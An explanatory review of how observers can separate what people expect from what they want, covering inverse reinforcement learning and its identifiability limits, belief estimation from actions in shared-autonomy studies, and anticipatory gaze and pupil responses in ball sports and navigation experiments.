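# Anticipatory gaze, corrections and surprise as evidence of what a person expects to happen

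## Why choices alone do not show what a person expects

An observer can estimate what a person expects to happen from their anticipatory gaze, corrective actions and reactions of surprise. People look towards the place where they think an object will appear, correct a movement while still making it, and react when something turns out differently from what they predicted. Psychologists study these signals to learn about perception and learning, and engineers use gaze to estimate what the user of an assistive robot wants.

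Economists and computer scientists estimate what people want by observing their choices. But a choice depends on both what a person wants and what they expect each option to lead to, so different combinations of wants and expectations can produce the same choice. Someone who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning may expect rain, or may expect sun and want shade.

### Expectation, desire and two kinds of belief

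An expectation is the probability a person gives to an outcome, while a desire is the value they put on it. A person can have one without the other. A dental patient expects the injection to hurt but does not want it to, and a lottery player wants the jackpot but usually does not expect to win it. A goal is narrower than a desire because it is the outcome the person is currently acting to bring about. A reward function formally describes desire by assigning a number to each state or outcome.

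Expectations rest partly on beliefs about the current state of the world and partly on beliefs about its dynamics, that is, about which state follows from which action or event. A person's beliefs about dynamics make up their internal dynamics model, which may differ from the real dynamics. It is easy to run the two sorts of belief together. A driver who skids may not have noticed the ice, which is a mistake about the state, or may have seen it and thought that tyres grip ice well enough, which is a mistake about the dynamics. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), on computer models that infer people's goals and beliefs, keeps them apart in the usual way: the belief is a probability distribution over the present state (over where each object might be, for instance), and a separate set of transition probabilities covers how the state changes. An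 expectation combines the two:

$$P(s' \mid a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the person gives to the world being in state $s$ now, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability they give to state $s'$ coming next if they take action $a$ in state $s$. The sum runs over all the states they think possible.

### How reward and believed dynamics enter a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the method together with its older counterpart in economics. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences, which Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips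 from Google Maps.

Much of this work starts from the softmax rule, which turns the values of the available actions into probabilities of choosing them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that action to the person, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action $a'$ open to them. The rule describes someone who usually picks the best action and sometimes a worse one. The probabilities depend only on differences in value. If the person has two actions and one is worth about 2.2 more, they pick it nine times in ten.

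The value itself comes from the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for getting from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next state, including everything the person can still do from there, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Each possible next state therefore counts by how good it is multiplied by how probable the person thinks it is. The choice depends on the person's internal dynamics model, $T$, even if that model is wrong. An observer who sees only actions can infer differences in $Q$, but can't separate $R$ from $T$, because $Q$ combines them into one number.

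An observer who sees only a person's choices has far more unknowns to work out than the choices can determine. With two actions and ten states, a complete record of behaviour gives ten numbers, one choice probability per state. By Rawat and Rust's count, there are 211 unknowns behind those choices, made up of the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about how the state changes.

Even an observer who knows the dynamics exactly cannot recover a unique reward function from a person's choices. Adding a bonus for arriving in a state and an equal penalty, suitably discounted, for leaving it does not change the person's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, without further assumptions, this ambiguity remains however rich the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains why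 a good fit can mislead. For any pattern of choice in which every action has a positive probability, there is a reward function that reproduces it, but if the person did not choose by the assumed rule, that function may not be theirs.

Choices also leave a person's beliefs uncertain. A commuter who avoids the motorway may dislike motorways or may think this one is jammed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling such decisions, points out that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs. A belief that the motorway is jammed then looks like a preference for side roads, and the estimate will mislead anyone predicting what the commuter will do after hearing that the motorway is clear.

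### Two cups and a joystick

Suppose a user steers a robot arm towards one of two cups with a joystick, and pushes the stick to the right. They may want the right-hand cup and believe the stick works normally, or they may want the left-hand cup and believe the stick is reversed, so that pushing it right sends the arm left.

Let the cup they want be worth $\log 9$ (about 2.2) to them and the other cup nothing, and let the task end when the arm gets there, so that no later value enters. A user who wants the right-hand cup and trusts the stick gives the push to the right a value of $\log 9$ and the push to the left a value of 0. A user who wants the left-hand cup and thinks the stick reversed arrives at the same two values. By the softmax rule each of them pushes right with probability $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. If the observer held the two explanations equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

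$$P(\text{wants right, stick normal} \mid \text{push right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Seeing the push does not help the observer tell which explanation is right. Even a hundred pushes would not help, as long as the user's beliefs stay the same, because each push multiplies the weight of both explanations by 0.9.

The push does carry some information, which comes out when the observer also admits the two combinations that would make it a slip:

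| The user wants | The user believes the stick is | Probability of a push to the right | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-hand cup | normal | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| left-hand cup | reversed | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| right-hand cup | reversed | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| left-hand cup | normal | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

So the observer learns that the user probably has one of two combinations of desire and belief, but learns nothing about the desire or the belief on its own. The probability that the user wants the right-hand cup is still 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and so is the probability that the user thinks the stick is normal.

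In practice, most observers would assume that people know which way a joystick works. An observer who gives the normal-stick explanation a 95% probability before the push still gives it 95% afterwards, so all of that confidence comes from the assumption. The formal version of the assumption is rational expectations, under which people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption. It lets the observer estimate $T$ from what actually happens and treat it as known. This helps an observer who wants to infer the person's reward, but it can't reveal whether the person's beliefs are wrong, because it assumes they are right.

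The observer can instead fix the reward. If the observer has told the user to fetch the right-hand cup, and the user is willing, then after one push to the right the probability that the user thinks the stick is normal rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Rawat and Rust describe a case from professional tennis, in which economists could estimate how servers believed the direction of a serve changes their chance of winning the game. They could do this because it is reasonable to suppose that a server values winning at 1 and losing at 0, though they also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses the same approach in an experiment where participants choose between two cages, one of them correct. The reward for a right answer is treated as known, and the participant's belief varies with the evidence.

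### Estimating beliefs from actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, gave an early statement of the problem in machine learning, along with a method. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already noted that an expert's behaviour depends on both the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, but their algorithm, as Reddy and colleagues point out, assumed that those beliefs matched the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues let the two differ. They proposed that a user who performs badly may be acting close to optimally for a world that works as the user imagines, and that an observer can fit a model of that imagined world to the user's actions.

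The usual way to fit a dynamics model is to record states, actions and the states that came next. That would recover the real dynamics. What the user expected to come next may never have happened, so Reddy and colleagues had only the states and the actions to go on. They gave the user several tasks with known rewards and minimised

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i} \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

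where $i$ numbers the tasks and $D_i$ holds the recorded pairs of state and action for task $i$. The first term is small when the softmax rule makes the recorded actions probable. In the second, $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and the constant $\rho$ sets how heavily a gap counts. Each task has its own $Q$, because each has its own reward, but all of them share one $T$, which is the estimate of the user's internal dynamics model.

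The main constraint is that one model of the user's beliefs must fit several tasks. With a single task, the fitted model may predict that whatever the user does leads straight to the best next state for that task, such as the target in a navigation task. This degenerate solution accounts for the actions but contains no information about the user's beliefs. With several tasks, the same action in the same state must lead to the same believed result whichever target the user has, so far fewer models fit the actions. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed results to states that some real action could reach.

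Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users to whom they had given false beliefs. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares and confused the four direction keys. Estimates of the user's beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the confusion was much easier to identify when it was the same on every square than when it varied from square to square. Another user steered a point mass as if inertia did not exist, and the fitted parameters matched that false belief exactly. In a further test on the grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward of a user who confused the keys when run on the assumption that the user knew the real dynamics. It succeeded when given the internal dynamics model that the researchers had estimated beforehand. Estimating reward and beliefs at the same time, with a variant of Herman and colleagues' algorithm,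 beat chance but did much worse than first estimating the beliefs on tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct dynamics too hard to learn.

Twelve people, with an average age of 24, played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task. Each player had 9 to 18 practice rounds, then 45 rounds alone and 45 with help, in an order that varied between players. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the model that best fitted their actions was a slower version of the game.

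The help was a form of shared autonomy, in which a user and a program share control of a machine and the program helps with the goal it infers. Intent inference means estimating that goal while the user is still acting. The program used the estimated internal model to predict the state that the player's key press would produce, then fired whichever thruster came closest to producing that state in the real game. Players succeeded more often and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001), and their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that they had landed between the flags rose from 1.92 to 4.00, which is only the midpoint of the scale.

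The improvement fits the idea that players believed in a slower game, but nobody measured that belief in any other way, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the true internal model of human users is unknown. They also suggest that a person may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too much to compute. Slow reactions could produce a similar result, since a player who cannot keep up with a fast game would also do better with a program that makes the game calmer. The rewards were known only in the sense that players had heard the rules, so the method would have misread a player who enjoyed flying fast. The model was also small, with at most seven physical parameters, of which game speed mattered by far the most.

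*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) proposed a method of the same name that uses an agent's actions and observations to jointly estimate its rewards, the dynamics it assumes and its changing belief about the current state. The method recovered all three for a simulated animal foraging at two food boxes. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended it to continuous states and actions, again with a simulated agent whose true beliefs the researchers knew.

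### What later work has added

One way to make joint estimation workable is to specify in advance how wrong the person is likely to be. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates reward and believed dynamics together, using a prior on how accurate the expert's model is. In the joystick case, this prior is the observer's 95%, made explicit and adjustable.

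*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which future actions remain possible when the observer cannot tell which model the agent has. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices between two options do not reveal how attentive the person was or which option they lean towards by default, although both affect the choice. For any proposed reward function, some set of defaults makes it fit the observed choice probabilities exactly, so a richer model or more choices of the same kind do not help.

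*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines the assumption, made by Reddy and colleagues among others, that a person's way of acting stays fixed. After watching the arm for a minute, the joystick user will no longer think the stick is reversed, so that belief may be gone before an observer has seen enough choices to estimate it.

Other researchers have changed what they try to infer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally models a person who oversees an AI system but sees only part of what it did. The model explicitly includes the person's belief about the rest, as a probability distribution over possible courses of events. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the model of choice and trains a program on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that even a gesture can count as evidence of a goal. This approach is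 practical where such examples exist, but it does not estimate the user's beliefs. In the two-cup case, the program will choose whichever pairing was more common in its training examples.

### Signals other than choice

A readout is a measurable signal from which an observer estimates a hidden belief or desire. A choice depends on both, so different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same choice. To tell them apart, the observer needs a second readout that depends on them differently. Possible second readouts occur before, during and after an action.

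Anticipatory gaze is a look at a place before an expected event happens there. In the two-cup case, a glance at the left-hand cup before the push would favour the reversed-stick explanation. The eyes can jump quickly from one place to another (a saccade), pause on one place (a fixation), or continuously follow a moving object (smooth pursuit). An anticipatory look is often a saccade to a spot where there is nothing to see yet, followed by a fixation there until the event happens.

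A corrective action is a change to an ongoing action, made because the predicted or observed result differs from the goal. The user who pushes the stick right and pulls it back before the arm moves has presumably predicted a result they did not want. Corrections depend on the person's goal as well, so they do not reflect expectation alone.

Surprise reactions follow an outcome that the person did not predict. They include widening of the pupil, electrical responses in the brain, and visible changes in the face or in movement. Researchers compare them with three quantities. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the person gave to the outcome, so an outcome they thought 90% likely has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and one they thought 10% likely has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Bayesian surprise is how far an observation changes the person's beliefs, measured as the divergence between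 the beliefs before and after it. Tossing a coin that the person knows to be fair produces one bit of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise about the coin, because their beliefs about it do not change. Reward prediction error is the value of an outcome minus the value the person expected, so it can be positive or negative. A reaction that tracks this error depends partly on what the person wants, while surprisal depends only on probability. If the arm fetches the cup the user did not expect, and the tea in it is just as good, the surprisal is high and the reward prediction error is zero.

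## Anticipatory gaze: looking where something is expected to be

A tennis player returning a serve looks at an empty patch of court, and a moment later the ball lands near it. The ball was still in the air elsewhere when the player looked, so it cannot have attracted the look, and the player must have estimated where it was going. An observer can use an eye tracker to record where and when the player looked, and infer the estimate from that.

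### What counts as anticipatory gaze

Most looks are not anticipatory. Often the eyes react to something that has already happened, usually with a saccade that starts about 200 milliseconds after it. Someone searching for their keys looks at the table, the shelf and the coat in turn, and each look shows only that they thought the keys might be there. Bright or moving objects, which psychologists call salient, also attract the eyes, even when the person had no expectations about them.

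A single look may have several explanations. A driver who glances at a side road may expect a car to come out of it, may be checking whether one is there, or may have noticed a bright sign. A saccade that starts before an event cannot be a response to it, so timing rules out some reactive looks. To rule out salience as well, an experimenter can keep what the person sees the same and change only what they have learned to expect.

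*Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* describes an experiment by Hunnius and Bekkering in which infants watched an actor use everyday objects, sometimes in the usual way (bringing a hairbrush to the head) and sometimes in an odd way (bringing it to the mouth). The infants looked ahead to the place where people normally use the object, even when the actor was moving it somewhere else. If they had relied only on the movement they saw, and not on what they knew about the object, they would have looked at the mouth when the actor moved the hairbrush towards it.

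The number of fast eye movements people make can be a misleading measure of how much they predict. In *Gaze Tracking of Pitched Balls in Coupled and Uncoupled Tasks*, Clutter and Fogt had 15 people watch an approaching ball, which a net stopped 2.44 metres in front of them. The participants either began to swing a bat at the ball or judged how high it would pass. They made rapid gaze shifts on 53.0% of pitches when judging and on 39.7% when swinging (p = 0.039), but the number of shifts towards the place where the ball would end up did not differ between the tasks. The extra shifts when judging seem to have come earlier, while the ball was still on its way to the net.

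### How players watch a bouncing ball

In cricket, the ball usually bounces once before it reaches the batsman, who sees it for little more than half a second. Land and McLeod (2000), in *From eye movements to actions*, reported that batsmen watch the bowler release the ball, make a saccade to the place where they expect it to hit the ground, wait there for the bounce, and then follow the ball for another 100 to 200 milliseconds.

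Good batsmen made the first saccade sooner than poor ones, but *Studies of Vision in Cricket*, a review, reports that only three people were compared: a professional, a successful amateur and an amateur whom the researchers classed as incompetent. All three faced a machine that bowled at 90 kilometres an hour.

In *Predictive eye movements in natural vision* (2011), Hayhoe, McKinney and colleagues found that skilled squash players made a saccade to where the ball would be after it bounced off the wall. Their starting point is that the brain takes time to process what the eyes see, so a player who reacts only to the current image is always slightly late. A possible solution is to predict the next state from the current one and from past experience of how things behave.

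People without much training look ahead too. *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* reports usable eye recordings from 72 people, some autistic and some not, who hit a bouncing ball in a virtual racquetball court. They followed the ball's early flight with smooth pursuit, then made a large saccade ahead of it to a spot just above where it would bounce. They kept their eyes there for 182 milliseconds on average, until the ball caught up, then tried to track it onto the racquet with more pursuit and small saccades. Both groups did this, and the timing and size of the large saccade did not differ between them.

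One reason the eyes jump ahead is that they can't follow a very fast object smoothly. *Spatial Accuracy of Predictive Saccades Determines the Performance of Continuous Visuomotor Action* gives the upper limit of smooth pursuit as about 40 to 50 degrees a second. A ball moving at 90 kilometres an hour, close to the ground and four metres from a batsman whose eyes are 1.5 metres up, crosses his view at more than 100 degrees a second. But the head can turn as well, so speed may not be the reason for the saccades. One suggestion in *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts*, a study of elite cricket batters, is that they let the eyes avoid the sudden change in the ball's angular speed at the bounce, which would make it easier to pick the ball up again afterwards.

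Players who look ahead to get ready to track the ball may choose a convenient place to wait, not necessarily the exact place where they think the ball will be. Researchers disagree about where the saccade lands. In *Saccades to future ball location reveal memory-based prediction* (Diaz, Cooper and colleagues, 2013), unskilled players could move their heads and bodies freely as they hit a virtual ball that bounced once. When the researchers changed the ball's elasticity, the players adjusted where they looked before the bounce to suit the ball's new path after it. *Predictive Eye Movements in Natural Vision* (2015), a conference abstract that shares its title with the squash study, reports that players aim their gaze at a point the ball will pass after the bounce, and that they allow for the ball's speed as well as its elasticity.

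In *Predictive eye movements when hitting a bouncing ball*, Mann, Nakamoto and colleagues (2019) recorded 23 novices hitting virtual tennis balls that took 300, 550 or 800 milliseconds to get from the bounce to the racquet. The novices made a predictive saccade in two-thirds of trials. It landed several degrees above the bounce point and was not aimed at where the ball would be shortly afterwards. Mann and colleagues presume that looking there makes it easier to track the ball after the bounce.

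Both findings are compatible with players looking higher when they expect a higher bounce. They differ on whether an observer can assume that players look at the spot where they think the ball will be.

### Calculating a believed bounce from a fixation

Suppose for now that the player does look at a point on the ball's expected path. The ball hits the floor at a vertical speed $v$, and its elasticity $e$ is the ratio of its rebound speed to its impact speed. Its height $t$ seconds after the bounce is then

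$$h = e\,v\,t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With an impact speed of 9 m/s, a ball with an elasticity of 65% leaves the floor at 5.85 m/s and is 0.97 metres up after 0.2 seconds. A ball with an elasticity of 85% leaves at 7.65 m/s and is 1.33 metres up. To get from a fixation to a belief, the observer turns the equation round:

$$e = \frac{h + \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2}{v\,t}$$

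A player who looks at a height of 1.15 metres, where the ball will be 0.2 seconds after it bounces, seems to believe the ball's elasticity is about 75%.

An eye tracker measures an angle, so the observer also needs to know how far away the player is looking. If the player's eyes are 1.6 metres up and the ball will be two metres away by then, a player expecting the 65% ball looks about 17 degrees below the horizontal, and a player expecting the 85% ball looks about 8 degrees below. At this distance, an error of one degree changes the estimated elasticity by only about two percentage points.

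Guessing wrongly which moment the player has in mind causes a larger error. A ball with an elasticity of 85% is 1.04 metres up after 0.15 seconds. If a player looks at that height and the observer assumes 0.2 seconds, the equation gives an elasticity of 69%, so a player who expected a very bouncy ball appears to have expected an ordinary one.

A single fixation can't show how a person's expectation is spread across possible outcomes. A player who looks at 1.15 metres may be sure that the elasticity is 75%, or may think that a 65% ball and an 85% ball are equally likely and look halfway between the two paths. A series of fixations can separate these beliefs, because a 65% or 85% ball will surprise the player who was sure of 75%, while the player who expected one of the two will only learn which it is.

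### Estimating a player's expectations from ball to ball

Harris, Arthur and colleagues (2022), in *Task-evoked pupillary responses track precision-weighted prediction errors and learning rate*, used series of fixations in this way. Forty-four people aged 18 to 30, none of whom had played racquet sports in virtual reality before, stood in a virtual court and hit balls back towards a target on the front wall. All the balls looked like tennis balls, but some had an elasticity of 65%, which matched their appearance, and others had an elasticity of 85%, which made them bounce unlike real tennis balls. Both types followed the same path to the floor and hit it at 9 m/s, so players could not see which type a ball was until it bounced.

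The probability of a normal ball shifted between 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83 over the session. Nobody told the players about these shifts or about the two types of ball. The ball vanished when it touched the racquet, so the players could learn about its elasticity only from the bounce. The analysis covered two blocks of 72 balls per person. Another two blocks belonged to a separate study of anxiety.

Harris and colleagues measured the vertical angle of the last fixation before each bounce. They compared it with the angle on the previous trial, rather than using an equation like the one above to convert it into an elasticity. They counted a drop of more than one standard deviation as a shift towards expecting a normal ball, and a rise of more than one standard deviation as a shift towards expecting a bouncy one. This method does not require the player to look exactly at the ball's future path, so the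 disagreement about where saccades land matters less, but it discards the size of each shift.

They then fitted a hierarchical Gaussian filter to each person's record. This is a model of how someone learns a probability that may itself be changing. It starts with what the person sees, here a normal bounce ($u = 1$) or a bouncy one ($u = 0$). The level above holds the person's belief about how likely a normal bounce is, in the form of a mean $\mu_2$ and a variance $\sigma_2$. A standard formula turns the mean into a probability, and each ball changes it:

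$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_2}}, \qquad \mu_2^{\text{new}} = \mu_2 + \sigma_2\,(u - p)$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The term $u - p$ is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and the probability the person gave it. Multiplying it by $\sigma_2$ gives the precision-weighted prediction error, which is large when the person was both wrong and unsure. For example, a player might give a normal bounce a probability of 0.8 and then see a bouncy one. The probability falls to 0.73 if the player is fairly sure of that figure (a variance of 0.5), and to 0.45 if the player is unsure (a variance of 2).

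The top level of the model represents the person's belief about volatility, which is how quickly the probability of a normal bounce changes. Someone who thinks it changes quickly stays unsure and learns more from each ball. A separate part of the model describes how the belief leads to a higher or lower look, with some noise. Fitting the model means finding the settings that make the person's observed sequence of looks probable. This gives a belief, a prediction error and a learning rate for every ball.

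For comparison, Harris and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model, an older learning model in which each prediction error changes the expectation by a fixed fraction of that error. The looks were about 2,049 times more probable under the hierarchical model, so the players seem to have learned faster at some times than at others. Harris and colleagues point out that this better fit does not show that the brain carries out Bayesian inference.

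The models were fitted to gaze alone, so the researchers could check them against pupil size, which they had recorded during the same trials. Earlier experiments had linked pupil size to surprise in simpler tasks, such as learning which tone goes with which picture. The researchers took the largest pupil size in a three-second window, subtracted the size just before the trial, and tested whether this response rose and fell with each quantity in the player's model. They repeated the tests with a simulated ideal observer, which learned as well as possible from the same balls.

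| Quantity in the model | p-value, models fitted to each player's gaze | p-value, ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of a normal bounce | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Believed volatility | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Precision-weighted prediction error | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.054 |

The player's pupils widened more when the model fitted to that player's own gaze gave a larger prediction error or a faster learning rate. Pupil size did not depend on how bouncy the player believed the ball to be. Gaze before the bounce therefore reflected what the player expected, while pupil size reflected how far the bounce differed from that expectation.

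The comparison with the ideal observer is the more useful result for estimating beliefs. Both models received the same sequence of balls, but only the one fitted to the player's gaze predicted the player's pupil response. The difference between the models was significant for prediction errors (p = 0.006) and for learning rates (p < 0.001). The player's gaze must therefore have contained some information about what that player expected that the order of the balls did not provide.

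The effect was moderate and did not appear in everyone. The two positive results rest on 32 of the 44 players, and many of those had a relationship close to zero or negative. Preparing a movement also changes the pupil, and players began their swing about 50 milliseconds earlier or later depending on the type of ball. Harris and colleagues think this probably did not affect the peak they measured. They also note that eye movements are noisy and that the height of a look does not translate directly into a belief. The finding about volatility is weak evidence either way, because the experiment had no calm periods to compare with the changeable ones.

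### Looking at a goal that has disappeared

Gaze can also follow something that a person remembers but can no longer see. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, tested this with a navigation task often called the firefly task. Three monkeys and five people used a joystick to steer across a virtual plain. A circular target appeared briefly on the ground, and they had to steer to where it had been and stop there. The plain had no landmarks, so they had to use the flow of its texture to work out how far and in which direction they had moved, and so where the target now lay relative to them.

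Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues chose eye tracking because it offered a more direct way of measuring beliefs than estimating them from actions. They cite work on such estimation by Reddy and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, but note that nobody had yet applied these techniques successfully to tasks in which both the situation and the actions vary continuously.

To test whether the eyes followed the target, they calculated where someone would look if they kept their eyes on its centre throughout. As a person steers towards a place on the ground, it moves towards the middle of their view and then further down. If the target is $x$ metres to the side and $y$ metres ahead, and the eyes are at height $H$, the gaze should point roughly

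$$\arctan\frac{x}{y} \text{ to the side} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arctan\frac{H}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}} \text{ below the horizontal}$$

The eyes did move in this way, slowly and mostly without saccades while the person or monkey was steering. The researchers measured the agreement with a tracking index, the square root of the share of variation in eye position that the calculation explained. An index of 1 would mean the eyes never left the invisible target. In the half-second after the target vanished, the index was 0.71 for people and 0.73 for monkeys. By the last half-second of the trial, it had fallen to 0.18 for people and 0.35 for monkeys.

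Squaring the index shows that, for people, the target's position explained about half of the variation in gaze at the start of the journey and about 3% at the end, typically 2.7 seconds later. The relationship was still there, but one person's gaze near the end of one trial would be a poor predictor of where the target was.

A low index may mean that the eyes stopped following the target, or that they followed it to the wrong place. The calculation used the target's true position, and by the end a person's belief about that position may have been well off. People's beliefs about their own movement were inaccurate to begin with. Without feedback they overshot, travelling 1.21 metres for each extra metre of target distance and turning 1.78 degrees for each extra degree of target angle. With feedback, these figures fell to 0.95 and 1.15.

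People who tracked the target more accurately with their eyes also stopped closer to it. That would make sense if gaze and steering both followed the same belief about where the target was, right or wrong. Inattention could produce the same pattern, since a distracted person would both look and steer badly. People steered less precisely when the researchers made them keep their eyes still, so eye movements seem to help a person keep track of the target as well as showing where they think it is.

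The person looks towards the target because they are trying to reach it, and where they look depends on where they think it is. An observer who already knows the person's goal can therefore use their gaze to learn about that belief, as Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues did. An observer first learns what the goal probably is if they don't already know it.

Knowing a person's goal can in turn reveal their belief about dynamics. In the example of the joystick user with two cups, a push to the right left all the observer's probabilities at 0.5. Suppose that, four times in five, users glance at the cup they want before they push, and that this user glances at the left-hand cup and then pushes right. The glance raises the probability that they want the left-hand cup to 0.8. Because they then pushed away from that cup, the probability that they think the stick is reversed rises to 0.74.

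Someone who acts on purpose usually expects to get what they are aiming for. Gaze at a goal is therefore poor evidence of whether the person expects a thing or wants it, and it would make little difference here if users looked at the cup they expected the arm to reach. Gaze in the bouncing ball case is better evidence of expectation. A player wants to hit the ball but has no particular reason to want a high or low bounce, so when they look higher than before, a change in expectation is the more likely explanation.

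### Whether interception requires prediction

Some researchers think people can intercept a moving object without predicting where it will go. On this view, known as online visual control, people keep adjusting their movement to what they see at each moment.

A fielder catching a high ball shows how this could work. Suppose that the fielder is standing exactly where the ball will come down, and ignore air resistance. The ball approaches at a constant horizontal speed $w$ and stays in the air for a time $T$. At time $t$ it is $w(T - t)$ metres away and $\tfrac{1}{2} g t (T - t)$ metres up, so the angle $\alpha$ at which the fielder sees it above the horizon satisfies

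$$\tan \alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} g t (T - t)}{w (T - t)} = \frac{g}{2w}\, t$$

If a ball will land where the fielder is standing, the tangent of its angle of elevation grows at a constant rate. The growth slows down if the ball will land in front of the fielder and speeds up if it will land behind. A fielder who runs forwards when the growth slows down and backwards when it speeds up will reach the landing point in time, without ever having a belief about where that point is.

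Fink, Foo and Warren tested this in virtual reality by sending fly balls to a dozen experienced ball players, according to 80 Percent Mental's *Virtual Reality Lab Proves How Fly Balls Are Caught* (2010). Three theories of how people catch predict much the same behaviour for ordinary balls, so the researchers made some of the balls follow physically impossible paths. Brown University (2010), where they worked, announced that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball. Warren was more careful, saying that players do not necessarily predict the landing point from the first part of the flight and might instead let the ball's visual motion lead them to it.

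A pure strategy of adjustment doesn't explain how people can often tell that a ball is out of reach without starting to run. Researchers at the University of Barcelona say that earlier models cannot account for this, and they offer one that does, because it indicates where the ball will go relative to the player. When people in virtual reality moved to where they thought a ball would land, their paths and timing matched the model across different gravity levels and ball sizes.

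The view also does not easily explain how people track objects that disappear, since the player then has nothing to adjust to. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, a review, describes an experiment by Orban de Xivry and colleagues in which people followed a target that moved in a circle and repeatedly vanished for 0.4 to 1 second. Their eyes kept moving in the same direction as the hidden target. The best explanation was a memory of the target's motion that changed over time, since a fixed memory of its last direction would have sent the eyes in a straight line. In *Catching What We Can't See*, Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012) hid fly balls for 750 to 1,250 milliseconds while 24 people tried to intercept them with a mouse cursor. They suggest that feedback and prediction may work together, with memory and knowledge of the environment helping when the target is out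 of sight.

The dispute matters to an observer estimating beliefs mainly because some movements may not depend on a belief about the outcome. A fielder, for example, may run to the ball without predicting where it will land. Looks ahead of a bouncing ball are harder to explain without a prediction. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, the normal and bouncy balls were identical until they hit the floor, so players could not have used online information to look higher for one than for the other. If they looked higher after a run of bouncy balls, they must have remembered those balls.

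The players in the virtual racquetball experiments might have looked ahead of the ball without any internal model of how balls rebound. A habit of looking higher after a high bounce would be enough. That habit would still amount to an expectation about the next ball, which is what the observer wants to know. But if a ball came at a speed the player had never seen it travel, someone who understood the bounce could work out the new height, while someone with only a habit would look where they had looked before. The players allowed for changes in speed as well as elasticity, which is some evidence that they had learned more than a habit.

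### Players who do not look ahead

Even people with the same expectation may use their eyes differently. In *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception*, Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2024) reanalysed recordings of 41 people in a virtual court. A ball came from one of two places on the front wall, 21.5 degrees apart, and reached the player without bouncing in about 0.4 seconds. Each player faced six blocks of 20 balls. In some blocks the two sides were equally likely, and in others 70% or 90% of the balls came from one side. Three tones announced each ball, and the researchers recorded where the player was looking when the tones ended.

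Twenty-two players usually looked at one of the two places, as if guessing. The other 19 usually looked at the middle of the wall and relied on peripheral vision to pick up the ball, a strategy that Arthur and colleagues call a visual pivot. Few players mixed the two. The guessers hit as many balls after looking at the wrong side as after looking at the correct side (p = 0.94). The players who looked at the middle did slightly better overall, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The guessers followed the ball much more closely in flight, but all the measures of how closely a player tracked the ball explained at most 2% of the variation in success.

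*Neural Dynamics of Strategic Early Predictive Saccade Behavior in Target Arrival Estimation* reports a similar result for people who judged where and when a moving target would arrive. Those who made their predictive saccade early moved their eyes to the right place sooner and more accurately, but their final answers were no better than those of people who made it late.

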